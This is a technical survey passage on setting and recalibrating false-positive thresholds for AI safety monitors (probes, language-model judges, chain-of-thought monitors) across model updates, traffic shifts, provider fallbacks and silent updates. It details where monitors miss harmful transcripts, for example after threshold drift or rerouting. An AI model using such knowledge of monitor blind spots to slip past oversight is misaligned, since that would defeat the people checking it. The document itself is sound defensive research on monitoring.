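
A probe gives almost every transcript a different score, but a language model that rates suspicion from 0 to 100 tends to repeat a few round numbers, so there may be no threshold that gives an FPR near the target. Suppose 4 of 1,000 harmless transcripts score 95 or more and another 31 score exactly 90. A threshold of 95 gives an FPR of 0.4%, a threshold of 90 gives 3.5%, and no threshold gives a rate in between.

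Shire and Kim set the threshold at the lowest observed score at which the monitor flags at most 1% of the harmless calibration set, which is 95 in the example. If more than 1% of the harmless transcripts tie for the top score, they set the threshold to infinity, and the monitor never flags anything.

Ties can also break the order-statistic rule's guarantee. In the example, the fifth-highest score is 90, but flagging everything at or above 90 gives 35 false alarms. Tong and colleagues avoid this by flagging only scores strictly above the chosen one. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* does the same in code by setting its threshold to the next number the computer can represent above the fourth-highest of 192 scores, which allows at most three alerts.

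Letting the monitor reason before it decides can make its scores harder to use. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. It was more accurate with reasoning (80.6%) than without (76.9%). At a 1% FPR, however, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without. Reasoning pushed its scores towards 0 or 1, even when they were wrong. For example, the probability it gave that a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI tools was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. When harmless texts score that high, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them also misses many unsafe texts.

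The way the operator obtains the score matters too. Chegini and colleagues compared the probability that a model assigned to the word "unsafe" with the confidence it stated as a number from 0 to 100. When QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, didn't reason, the probability caught 30.6% of unsafe texts at a 1% FPR, and the stated confidence caught 10.0%. On several datasets the stated confidence caught none. The two scores mostly ranked the texts alike, so Chegini and colleagues attribute the gap to the coarseness of the stated numbers. When the model reasoned, the gap was smaller, with the probability catching 16.8% and the stated confidence 15.5%.

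Averaging a model's scores with and without reasoning worked best for detecting answers that contradicted their source documents. With averaging, QwQ-32B caught 58.0% of these answers at a 1% FPR, compared with 51.8% without reasoning and 39.2% with reasoning. Averaging requires two passes over each transcript.

Most of these monitors are small by current standards, but larger ones can have the same problem. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) used gpt-oss-safeguard, a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model that reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. So many of its scores were close to 1 that the threshold for a 1% FPR was within 0.00000001 of 1, and numerical noise decided some verdicts. The verdict changed between runs for 17% to 25% of requests, so Karne took a majority vote of three runs. Thresholds set for FPRs of 5% and 10% achieved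 4.0% and 7.2%. A row for such a monitor should state how many runs the operator combines and what FPR the threshold achieves.

### Matching the calibration set to real traffic

A threshold can be wrong even when it is listed for the right model, if the harmless transcripts used to set it came from the wrong source. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% FPR on Dolly's curated prompts, using five detectors and four models. On WildChat's real-user prompts, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations exceeded 5%. A simple linear probe, for example, had an FPR between 15% and 26%, depending on the model.

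Each threshold rested on only 200 prompts, so chance alone could produce measured rates of up to about 9%, but most of the 20 combinations were above that. When the researchers recalibrated one detector on equally small samples of real-user prompts from another collection, ToxicChat, its FPR stayed below the rate that the Dolly threshold had produced. The main problem was therefore the source of the prompts.

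Changing the traffic can move the false-positive rate about as much as changing the model. The linear probe's false-positive rates were three to five times the target. Most of the thresholds that failed closed in Shire and Kim's experiments drifted by a similar factor, although the two studies used different targets and detectors.

A threshold set on real-user prompts from one service can produce a different flag rate on those from another. Karne set seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts, then applied them to prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, where they flagged 2.0% to 3.6%. The two collections differ noticeably. For example, English makes up 46% of the WildChat sample and 79% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M sample.

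The error can also go in the other direction. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) tested three text classifiers on instructions for a kitchen robot, using thresholds set for a 1% FPR on WildChat. The classifiers flagged none of the harmless instructions. When an instruction only implied a harmful purpose, the robot completed the task without a flag in 87% to 95% of runs. After recalibration on harmless robot instructions, at an FPR of 1% to 3%, that share was between 50% and 90%. The chat thresholds had been too high for this traffic, but the absence of false alarms would have looked like a good result.

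Raising a threshold that was set too low reduces the monitor's measured detection rate. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated the linear probe on ToxicChat, its average detection rate on attacks fell from 95% to 71% on Llama 2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna, another open-weight model. The probe could not have reached the higher rates at a 5% FPR on real traffic.

Real traffic contains some harmful transcripts, and these collect at the top of the ranking, where the operator sets the threshold. A reviewer only needs to check the top. Suppose an operator calibrates the example monitor for a 0.1% FPR on 64,000 transcripts, of which 0.1% are harmful. About 82 transcripts will score above the correct threshold, 64 of them harmless and 18 harmful. A reviewer can read those 82 and the next few dozen, and remove the harmful ones.

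### Which harmful transcripts to count

The TPR column needs a named test set because the TPR can differ greatly between kinds of harm. On Llama 2, one detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested caught 11% of the jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safety training) in one family at an FPR of 5.4%, and all of them at an FPR of 7.6%. An average over many families would hide such a gap, so the table should list the TPR for each important kind of harm.

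The monitored model also affects which misses matter, because missing a harmful request does no harm if the model refuses it. Karne sent 647 indirectly worded harmful requests to Google's Gemma 4 31B, which answered 340 of them. At a 1% FPR, Qwen3Guard, a classifier that reads only the request, caught 55% of the requests that Gemma refused and 26% of those it answered. The other six monitors in the main comparison also did worse on the answered requests.

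A classifier like Qwen3Guard gives a request the same score whichever model receives it, so models with the same traffic can share its threshold and its FPR. The table needs a separate TPR for each model, because models differ in which requests they answer.

### Cost, shared rows and missing rows

The number of rows grows quickly. Four models with three reasoning settings, two monitor views and three kinds of traffic make 72 rows. If each row needed its own 6,400 transcripts, the operator would have to generate about 460,000, and as many again to measure the FPR separately. One set of transcripts can serve both monitor views, which halves the first figure to about 230,000. When only the monitor changes, the operator can rescore stored transcripts instead of generating new ones.

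For a language-model monitor, reading may cost more than generating. Reading 6,400 full transcripts at 29,100 tokens each takes about 186 million tokens, while reading only the reasoning, at 2,700 tokens each, takes about 17 million. An operator with a limited budget can calibrate the rows with the most traffic or the most dangerous tools to within 25% and the others to within 50%, which costs a quarter as much per row.

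Two models can share a row if the old threshold gives an acceptable FPR on the new model's harmless transcripts. Some updates pass easily. Across four late training steps of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, Shire and Kim found that the share of safe XSTest prompts flagged changed by a factor of 0.999 to 1.14. But the kind of update doesn't reliably predict whether it will pass, since other updates between instruction-tuned models moved the threshold far off target.

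The test also has to be large enough to detect a problem. If the new model's true FPR is 2%, twice the target, the monitor would still flag two or fewer of 200 harmless transcripts 24% of the time, and the operator would conclude that nothing had changed. It is safer to set limits in advance, such as 0.5% to 1.5%, and let the models share a row only if the whole 95% interval for the new model's FPR falls inside them. With 70 flags in 6,400 transcripts, the interval runs from about 0.85% to 1.4%, which passes. The operator should also run the harmful test set on the new model, because two models can have the same FPR and very different TPRs.

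A model with no row in the table should not go into unsupervised use on another model's threshold. The quickest remedy is to run at least 299 varied harmless prompts through the model, score the transcripts with the monitor, and flag anything that later scores above the highest of them. This keeps the chance of exceeding a 1% FPR below 5%. However, the average FPR is then only about 0.33%, so the example monitor would catch roughly 42% of harmful transcripts, compared with 57% at a 1% FPR.

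If even that has to wait, the operator can borrow the threshold of the most closely related model and lower it by a margin, so that extra false alarms are more likely than missed detections. The margin is a guess, and the new model's scores may have fallen by more. Until the table has a row for the new model, flags should go to human reviewers instead of blocking answers automatically, and reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

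## How can a threshold be carried over to a new model?

When a threshold no longer fits, an operator can either move it to match the new model's scores or correct the probe's inputs so that the old threshold fits again. Shire and Kim tried both on the updates in the first phase of their experiment, where eight of nine frozen thresholds had failed closed. Choosing a new threshold on harmless prompts was both the simplest remedy and the most reliable. The alternatives are useful mostly to operators who have no suitable harmless prompts.

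### Setting the threshold again

The operator runs the stored benign calibration set of about 1,000 prompts through the new model once, scores the new activations with the unchanged probe, and picks the threshold that flags 1% of the prompts. Nobody has to label the prompts, because the operator already knows they are harmless. The operator must have kept the prompts themselves, not only their old scores, and must be able to read the new model's activations at the probe's layer.

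After this re-set, the FPR averaged 0.98 to 1.02 times its target across Shire and Kim's nine cells. With fresh harmless prompts from the same source, it averaged 0.96 to 1.02 times the target. When the probe was a small neural network, the re-set also brought the FPR within a factor of two of its target in all nine cells. These are averages over many random splits, and a single re-set is less exact.

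Re-setting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but does not always restore the true-positive rate (TPR). After the update from the Mistral base model to its instruct version, the re-set cut the TPR on Aegis from 79% to 35.1%, below the probe's 39.6% on the old model. On WildGuardMix, the TPR fell from 71.3% before the update to 62.6% after the re-set. In the other seven cells, it was close to or above its old value.

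The harmless prompts have to come from the same population as the traffic. *The base case*, which also re-set thresholds on harmless inputs, found that the FPR returned to its target only when those inputs came from the population on which the threshold had been validated. In Karne's experiments, thresholds that flagged 1% of LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat prompts. Of 344 harmful requests, a linear probe missed 270 at the threshold set on WildChat and 326 at the one set on LMSYS.

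The operator also has to protect the calibration set from tampering, because even a few planted prompts can make the new threshold far too high.

*ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on phishing detection, recommends that after any update to the scoring system, operators freeze the updated system, collect a fresh set of legitimate examples, score them, and recompute the ranks before deploying it. Operators can follow this order only if they have advance notice of the update.

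### Rerunning tasks for monitors that read text

For a chain-of-thought or output monitor, the operator has to rerun the tasks with the new model to get new transcripts. The reruns should use the same system prompt, tools and reasoning setting as the deployment, since these can affect what the model writes.

The new model may misbehave even while doing a harmless task, so a reviewer should check the highest-scoring transcripts here too.

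Conversations are harder to rerun than single prompts because the user's later messages respond to what the old model wrote. When OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, it avoided this problem by having each model write only the last turn. But the earlier turns keep the old model's style, so a monitor that reads the whole conversation may give scores closer to the old ones than it would in actual use.

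The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of prompts does for a probe. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, the calibrated threshold that exceeded its intended FPR on new kinds of task also caught only one of 19 harmful cases in GPT-6 Luna's replies, compared with 11 at a lower fixed threshold.

### Matching the flag rate on unlabelled traffic

An operator without a trusted set of harmless prompts can use ordinary traffic instead. Quantile transfer sets the new threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of traffic as before. If a share π of the traffic is harmful, the monitor flags

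(1 − π) · FPR + π · TPR

of all transcripts. For the first section's example monitor with π = 1%, this is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 57%, or 1.56%. The operator would choose whichever threshold flags 1.56% of the new scores.

Shire and Kim tested this on batches of 1,000 prompts, 1% of them harmful. When the harmful share stayed the same, the FPR was 0.98 to 1.09 times its target. When the share rose from 1% to 5% at the same time as the update, the FPR on the Aegis pairs fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and the TPR fell to between 21% and 23%. With 25% harmful prompts, the TPR was 5% or less.

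Quantile transfer makes the monitor more permissive when harmful traffic increases. If 5% of the example monitor's transcripts are harmful, they use up nearly all of the 1.56% it may flag, so the threshold has to rise from 2.33 to about 3.05. The FPR then drops to 0.11% and the TPR from 57% to 29%, even if the model's scores haven't changed.

For a probe that reads prompts, the operator can easily keep the harmful share of traffic the same for both models by saving one batch and running it through each.

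Monitors that read the model's own text have no such remedy, because the new model may misbehave more or less often than the old one on the same tasks. If the old model misbehaved in 1% of transcripts and the new one does so in 0.1%, keeping the flag rate at 1.56% raises the example monitor's FPR to 1.5%. If the new model misbehaved more often than the old one, keeping the flag rate fixed would cause more misses.

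Any method that uses only unlabelled scores must make an assumption of this kind. Shire and Kim cite a result showing that, for probes that predict a model's errors, no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be well calibrated for every update.

A cruder method applies the two-moment formula to the old threshold as if it were a score, using the mean and standard deviation of the scores before and after the update. With a shift of 0.5 and a stretch of 1.3, the example monitor's threshold of 2.326 becomes 3.52. The formula relies on the score distribution keeping the same shape. Shire and Kim applied it to a different kind of detector, which scores prompts by similarity. For Qwen2.5, it cut the TPR to 0.3% or less at layers 4 to 26, and for Mistral it produced false-positive rates of 3 to 55 times the target. An operator who has scored 1,000 harmless prompts doesn't need the formula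 and can read the threshold directly from those scores.

### Correcting the probe's inputs

The remaining repairs in Shire and Kim's study keep the old threshold and change what the probe reads. A linear probe of their kind computes

s(x) = Σ wⱼ · (hⱼ − mⱼ)/dⱼ + b,

where mⱼ and dⱼ are the training mean and standard deviation of the j-th activation, hⱼ. Re-standardising means recomputing every mⱼ and dⱼ on the new model while keeping the weights wⱼ, the constant b and the threshold.

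This worked fairly well when Shire and Kim used the probe's training prompts, half of which were harmful. The FPR was then 1.01 to 1.71 times its target, and correcting the means alone gave about three quarters of the improvement. With traffic that was 1% harmful, however, the FPR was 4.7 to 9.8 times its target on Aegis and 22 to 24 times on WildGuardMix. In eight of the nine cells, that was worse than leaving the probe unchanged.

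In the original probe, each mⱼ in the formula lies halfway between the average harmless prompt and the average harmful one. Recomputing it on mostly harmless traffic fails because it moves mⱼ close to the harmless average, which raises every score by almost half the distance between the two classes' mean scores. For the example monitor that distance is 2.5, so the scores rise by about 1.25 and the FPR goes from 1% to about 14%, even without a model update.

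Re-standardising is most useful to an operator who has kept the training prompts but lost the calibration set. Setting a threshold directly on the harmless training prompts would be risky, because the probe was trained to give those prompts low scores, so the threshold would probably be too low.

Realignment tries to undo the update's effect on the activations. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a matrix that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones. The operator then applies the old probe to the converted activations.

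Duan tested realignment in 216 cells, 111 of which had lost enough AUROC to need repair. By his criterion, realignment repaired all 111, since it either recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised it above 0.70. Probes for personal information had degraded most, and their best AUROC after realignment was 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. As a control, Duan matched activations from different prompts. This made the AUROC much worse, so the successful matrices had captured a real correspondence between the two models.

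The threshold can still be wrong when the AUROC is good. Shire and Kim fitted matrices with ridge regression, which can rotate, stretch and squash the activations, and with the orthogonal Procrustes method, which can only rotate or reflect them. They tested each method on the nine cells of each phase and on their nine fine-tuning runs. The FPR missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with the Procrustes method.

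One possible reason is that ridge regression pulls its estimates towards the average, which narrows the spread of the scores and changes how many reach a threshold far out in the tail. Shire and Kim tested explanations like this, with mixed results.

None of the 27 probes had lost enough AUROC to need realignment, so the comparison is better evidence of realignment's side effects than of its benefits. Realignment makes sense for a probe whose ranking has got worse, and the operator should then set a new threshold on the realigned scores. But realignment may not improve even the ranking. Shire and Kim cite another study in which alignment closed much of the gap to a retrained probe but sometimes did worse than the unrepaired original. Retraining is more dependable where labels exist. It recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in 42 cells that Duan checked.

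An ordinary probe doesn't work on a model whose activations have a different number of dimensions from those it was trained on, which is common after a switch to another model family. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* instead describes each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations on a fixed set of anchor examples. Probes trained on these similarities in one model remained predictive on others, including much larger or smaller models of the same family, and they lost less performance after model updates than ordinary probes. But transfer was weaker for some models and occasionally failed even when the new model's activations contained the information the probe needed. Such a probe can also rank prompts well on two models but score them on different scales, so the operator would have to calibrate it on each.

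### One scale for every release

The methods so far produce a new number for each model, and every policy that uses the old number has to change with it. Berlin's method instead converts raw scores to a fixed scale on which each value stands for a particular false-positive rate. A threshold of 0.50 always means an FPR of 0.1%, whatever raw score that requires. Between 10% and 0.01%, the calibrated score for a false-positive rate p is

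c = −0.1 − 0.2 · log₁₀ p,

so each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds 0.2. An FPR of 0.3% corresponds to a calibrated score of about 0.40.

To fit the conversion, the operator sorts the harmless scores and labels each one with the FPR it would give as a threshold. Labeling the k-th highest of n scores as k/n slightly overstates its FPR, because new scores are a little less likely to exceed a score selected for being near the top of one sample. Berlin instead uses (k − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365). At a target of 0.1% with 50,000 transcripts, this changes the label by only about 0.6%, while sampling error is about 28%, so more data matters far more than the correction.

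A monotonic curve then joins the labelled points, and a second curve converts raw scores to the fixed scale. The operator ships the resulting file, which is under 200 KB, with the detector.

Berlin tested the method on a public dataset of 284,807 credit card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. He trained a simple fraud detector on 30% of the data, fitted the scale on 59,706 legitimate transactions, and measured the FPR on 139,315 others.

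| Calibrated score | Target FPR | Raw score needed | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.0008 | 10.05% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 0.0036 | 1.02% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.0207 | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.9993 | 0.0093% |

The raw scores are very unevenly spaced, and they don't show on their own that 0.02 is a strict threshold. At a calibrated score of 0.50, the detector caught 83% of the fraud. The 83% reflects the detector's quality, which converting the scores cannot improve.

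The test used one detector, with no retraining. The test shows that the scale can be accurate for a single release, but it doesn't measure how well a threshold carries over to the next release.

Berlin also designed the method for updates to the detector and assumed that harmless traffic stays much the same. Replacing the monitored model shifts the harmless scores, so the old curve becomes wrong. An operator can still use the scale by fitting a separate curve for each monitored model. A rule such as "block at 0.50" could then stay the same for every row in the table of thresholds. But fitting each curve would take as many harmless transcripts as setting an ordinary threshold for the same target.

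### What risk control guarantees

Risk control is a family of methods for choosing a threshold with a proven limit on an error rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) applies it to monitors that check a model's output as it is being written. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step whose score crosses the threshold, and a false alarm at any step of a safe output counts as one error. The limit therefore applies to whole tasks or conversations, so the operator doesn't have to work out how errors at separate steps add up.

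Their simpler rule picks the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

(false alarms in the calibration set + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of safe calibration transcripts and ε is the target. With 1,000 transcripts and a target of 1%, it allows nine false alarms. The guarantee is that the FPR will be at most 1% on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so a particular set can still give a higher rate. A stricter rule gives the same kind of guarantee as Tong and colleagues' rule but uses a more cautious bound. For a 5% chance of exceeding the target, it allows only three false alarms in 1,000, where theirs allows four.

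Schirmer and colleagues tested both rules on two models' solutions to mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model solved 26%. A third model scored each step. Both rules met their guarantees at targets between 5% and 50%, and they raised alarms about halfway through the wrong solutions. The researchers did not test whether a threshold set for one model would work on the other.

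A guarantee on false alarms doesn't ensure that the monitor catches harmful outputs. In the same study, false alarms were under control in two collections, but a monitor trained for the task caught nearly all harmful outputs in one, while Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% in the other. The method can limit missed detections instead, but the operator then needs labelled harmful transcripts.

All of these guarantees assume that calibration and deployment data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally likely. When a new harmless transcript is ranked by score with the n calibration transcripts, it is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. If there are no ties, the chance that its score exceeds the k-th highest calibration score is therefore k/(n + 1). With 999 calibration transcripts and k = 10, that is exactly 1%.

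A model update breaks this symmetry. If harmless transcripts from the new model tend to score higher than those from the old one, a new score is more likely to land near the top of the old calibration scores, and the calculation no longer holds. The operator can restore the guarantee by calibrating on harmless transcripts from the new model, but not by collecting more from the old one.

Even small changes in how a model runs can have this effect. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) studied conformal prediction, which uses a calibrated threshold to produce a set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. They ran eight small models under 12 combinations of numerical precision and temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answers. They kept the trained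 models and the questions the same.

One test used 4-bit precision and a low temperature on MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions, and aimed for answer sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time. With thresholds calibrated on the same settings, they contained it 90.2% of the time. With thresholds from the other 11 combinations of settings, the average was 63.9% and the worst case was 50.8%. Mismatched settings did little harm on some other models and question sets, and sometimes made the answer sets too cautious instead. The study measured answer sets rather than alarms, but a monitor that uses a language model's probabilities as its score depends on the same settings.

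When operators don't know which configuration is running, Doula and Mühlhäuser also suggest calibrating a threshold for each one and using the largest. The same method works for a monitor that may be used on any of several models, and it keeps the FPR at or below the target on all of them. Suppose the example monitor might be used on the original model, one that scores 0.5 higher or one that scores 0.5 lower. With the largest of the three thresholds, 2.83, the monitor catches 57% of harmful transcripts from the highest-scoring model, 37% from the original and 20% from the lowest-scoring. An operator who is more worried about misses than false alarms could use the smallest threshold instead, which would raise the FPR on the highest-scoring model to about 9%.

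### Reweighting old data and adjusting as flags arrive

Weighted conformal methods reuse old calibration data after the inputs have changed. Each old example x gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x),

which measures how much more common such inputs have become. If technical questions grow from 10% to 20% of traffic, each old technical question counts double and every other question counts 0.89. The operator then sets the threshold on the weighted scores.

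Reweighting old transcripts cannot correct a prompt probe's threshold after a model update. If users keep sending the same kinds of prompt, every weight is 1 and the threshold stays the same, even though the scores have changed. Reweighting is better suited to a monitor that reads text, because such a monitor gives a transcript the same score whichever model wrote it, so the update changes only how common each kind of transcript is. But the operator still has to estimate the weights, and enough of the old transcripts have to resemble the new model's.

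Estimating the weights can fail without any visible error. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested the method on four safety classifiers whose inputs had changed. Leong trained a simple model to tell old inputs from new ones by the classifiers' internal representations and calculated the weights from its output. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated old from new perfectly, so every old example got the same minimum weight and the weighting had no effect.

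Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions helped with one type of change. The prediction set then contained the true label for 88.5% of examples with Llama Guard, up from 55.5%, and for 89.5% with ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier, up from 69.0%. The target was 90%. Leong calibrated only on harmless prompts and tested only on harmful ones, so these gains may not hold for ordinary traffic. Two generations of model may also be easy to tell apart because their vocabularies can differ so much, and the weights could then collapse in the same way.

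Another approach adjusts the threshold continuously. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, combined weighting with a rule that updates the working error level αₜ after each decision:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. In monitoring, each false alarm would raise the threshold and each transcript without one would lower it slightly. They prove that the long-run error rate approaches the target for any sequence of scores and any weights, so the proof would still hold if the model were updated partway through. In their experiments the model stayed the same while the prompts drifted, and the weights did not consistently improve on the update rule with a well-chosen window of recent data.

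The rule requires feedback after every decision on whether it was an error. For false alarms, reviewers only have to judge the flagged transcripts, because an unflagged transcript can't be a false alarm. Low targets are a bigger problem. With α and γ both at 1%, the proof guarantees an error rate within 0.25 percentage points of the target only after 40,000 transcripts. A single false alarm also cuts the working level from 1% to 0.01%, which raises the threshold so much that the monitor would miss most harmful transcripts until the level recovered. A smaller step size would reduce these swings, but the same guarantee would then take more transcripts.

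The table compares the methods, with the FPR given as a multiple of its target.

| Method | What the operator needs | What has to hold | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | Harmless prompts run through the new model, or tasks rerun on it | The prompts or tasks match real traffic | 0.96–1.02 |
| Quantile transfer | Unlabelled traffic scored on both models | The harmful share stays the same | 0.98–1.09, or 0.12–0.31 on Aegis when the harmful share rose from 1% to 5% |
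| Re-standardise the inputs | The probe's training prompts | The reference has the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts as the training set | 1.01–1.71, or 4.7–24 on mostly harmless traffic |
| Realign the activations | The same prompts run through both models | A simple matrix can relate the two models' activations | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in 27 of 27 cases (ridge) or 13 of 27 (Procrustes) |
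| Berlin's fixed scale | A large harmless sample from each model | Harmless traffic stays the same after calibration | 0.93–1.02 for one fraud detector, with no update |
| Risk control | Labelled safe transcripts from the new model | Calibration and deployment data are exchangeable | Within its guarantees, with no update |
| Largest of several thresholds | A calibration set for each possible model | The model in use is one of those calibrated | Not measured for monitors; at most 1 in theory |
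| Weighted calibration | Old calibration data and unlabelled new inputs | The same input still gets the same score | Not measured for a model update |
| Continuous adjustment | A verdict on every flag | Enough transcripts for the long-run average to settle | Not measured for a model update |

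## How often do providers change models silently, and how can users tell?

An operator can only recalibrate a threshold after learning that the monitored model has changed. Operators who run the model on their own servers always know when it changes. Those who use it through a provider's API depend on the provider's announcements and their own tests. A silent update is a change that the provider doesn't announce or doesn't show in the model's name. The provider may put new weights behind the same name, change the software around the weights, or send some requests to a different model.

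### Pinned snapshots and moving aliases

A pinned snapshot is a model name that always refers to the same weights, while an alias is a name that the provider moves to newer weights from time to time. The two can look alike. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a pinned snapshot, but `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated version of that model. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic wrote that it typically moved aliases within a week of a new release and advised customers to use dated names in production.

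Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that other companies also keep a model's name the same while changing the model behind it. Google's cloud service has an alias that always points to the latest stable Gemini model. DeepSeek made ten documented releases under the name `deepseek-chat` in nineteen months.

Even a pinned snapshot lasts only until the provider retires it, and the retirement date can vary by host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Some hosts redirect requests for a retired model to another model instead of rejecting them. In January 2026, Together AI began answering requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a newer 14-billion-parameter one. An operator whose software still works after a retirement date should check which model is handling its requests.

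### Changes around fixed weights

Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a pinned model name, but the promise doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the software that picks each word. If a pinned model starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers an update to this infrastructure the most likely cause.

In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks before Anthropic found them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a fault like this raised a monitor's false-positive rate from 1% to 3.4% on the affected requests, the overall rate would rise to only about 1.4%, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

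A product's behavior can also change when the underlying model does not. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding tool, from high to medium on 4 March 2026. On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction to make answers less wordy, which it withdrew four days later because coding quality had suffered. The weights and the API stayed the same throughout. Anthropic reports that its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users described.

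Changes to reasoning effort or the system prompt can both change a monitor's scores. If a company monitored its employees' Claude Code sessions, its threshold could therefore have become outdated twice in six weeks while the model's name stayed the same.

### When a different model answers

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that check every request. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic's apps notified the user each time. API customers received a refusal unless they had switched on the fallback.

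Rerouting a small share of traffic can still affect a monitor's performance, because the classifiers reroute the topics where harm is most likely. Suppose the example monitor from the first section scores the fallback model's transcripts 0.5 lower, and the fallback model writes 5% of the harmless transcripts but half of the harmful ones. The overall FPR falls only from 1% to 0.96%, while the TPR falls from 57% to 47%.

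The remedy is to choose the threshold based on the model that answered rather than the model the operator requested. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, each response has a field that names the model behind the returned message, a marker in the text where one model hands over to another, and a list of every attempt. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes an evaluation tool, Inspect, that records the answering model automatically.

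An operator who logs only one of these fields can still misidentify the model. If the first model stops halfway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the partial text, but the stream's opening message has already named the first model. The transcript then contains text from both models, so neither model's threshold quite fits. For about an hour after a fallback, the API also sends later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model. Those turns contain no handover marker, so the operator has to check the list of attempts.

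The routing rules also change. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 after a suspension, it used a new classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* records an update to the biology classifier on 6 August and a newer fallback model, Opus 5, for biology requests. Cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. Each of these changes altered the mix of models behind one name. Instead of using Anthropic's default routing, API customers can name up to three fallback models, choosing only those they have already calibrated thresholds for.

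One of Fable 5's original safeguards, which applied to requests about developing frontier language models, would not have shown up in any of these fields. According to system card text quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness by modifying the prompt, adjusting the model's activations or applying a small fine-tune, without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

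Researchers and developers objected strongly, and Anthropic apologised within about a day and made the safeguard visible. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and ship sooner. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the change in its log for 11 June. For someone running a monitor, the original design was the worst case, because the model would have behaved differently on selected requests while every field in the response stayed the same. The 0.03% figure is an average over all customers, and a company that develops language models would have had a much larger share of its requests affected.

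### How often it happens

The best-known early evidence comes from GPT-4, whose share of generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites this as drift without a version change, but the original study compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled as different. Much of the fall occurred because the June version put markup around its code, so the raw output would not run even when the code inside was correct. The result shows that two versions of a model can format their answers very differently, but it is weak evidence of silent updates or of a loss of ability.

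Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months, collecting over 1.7 million responses. They detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, an endpoint-year is one endpoint tracked for one year.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
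|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

At the average rate, an operator who uses four endpoints can expect three or four changes a year. The rates for single providers are much less certain. For example, OpenAI had no detected changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, but its true rate could be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint-year, which would still produce no detections about 5% of the time.

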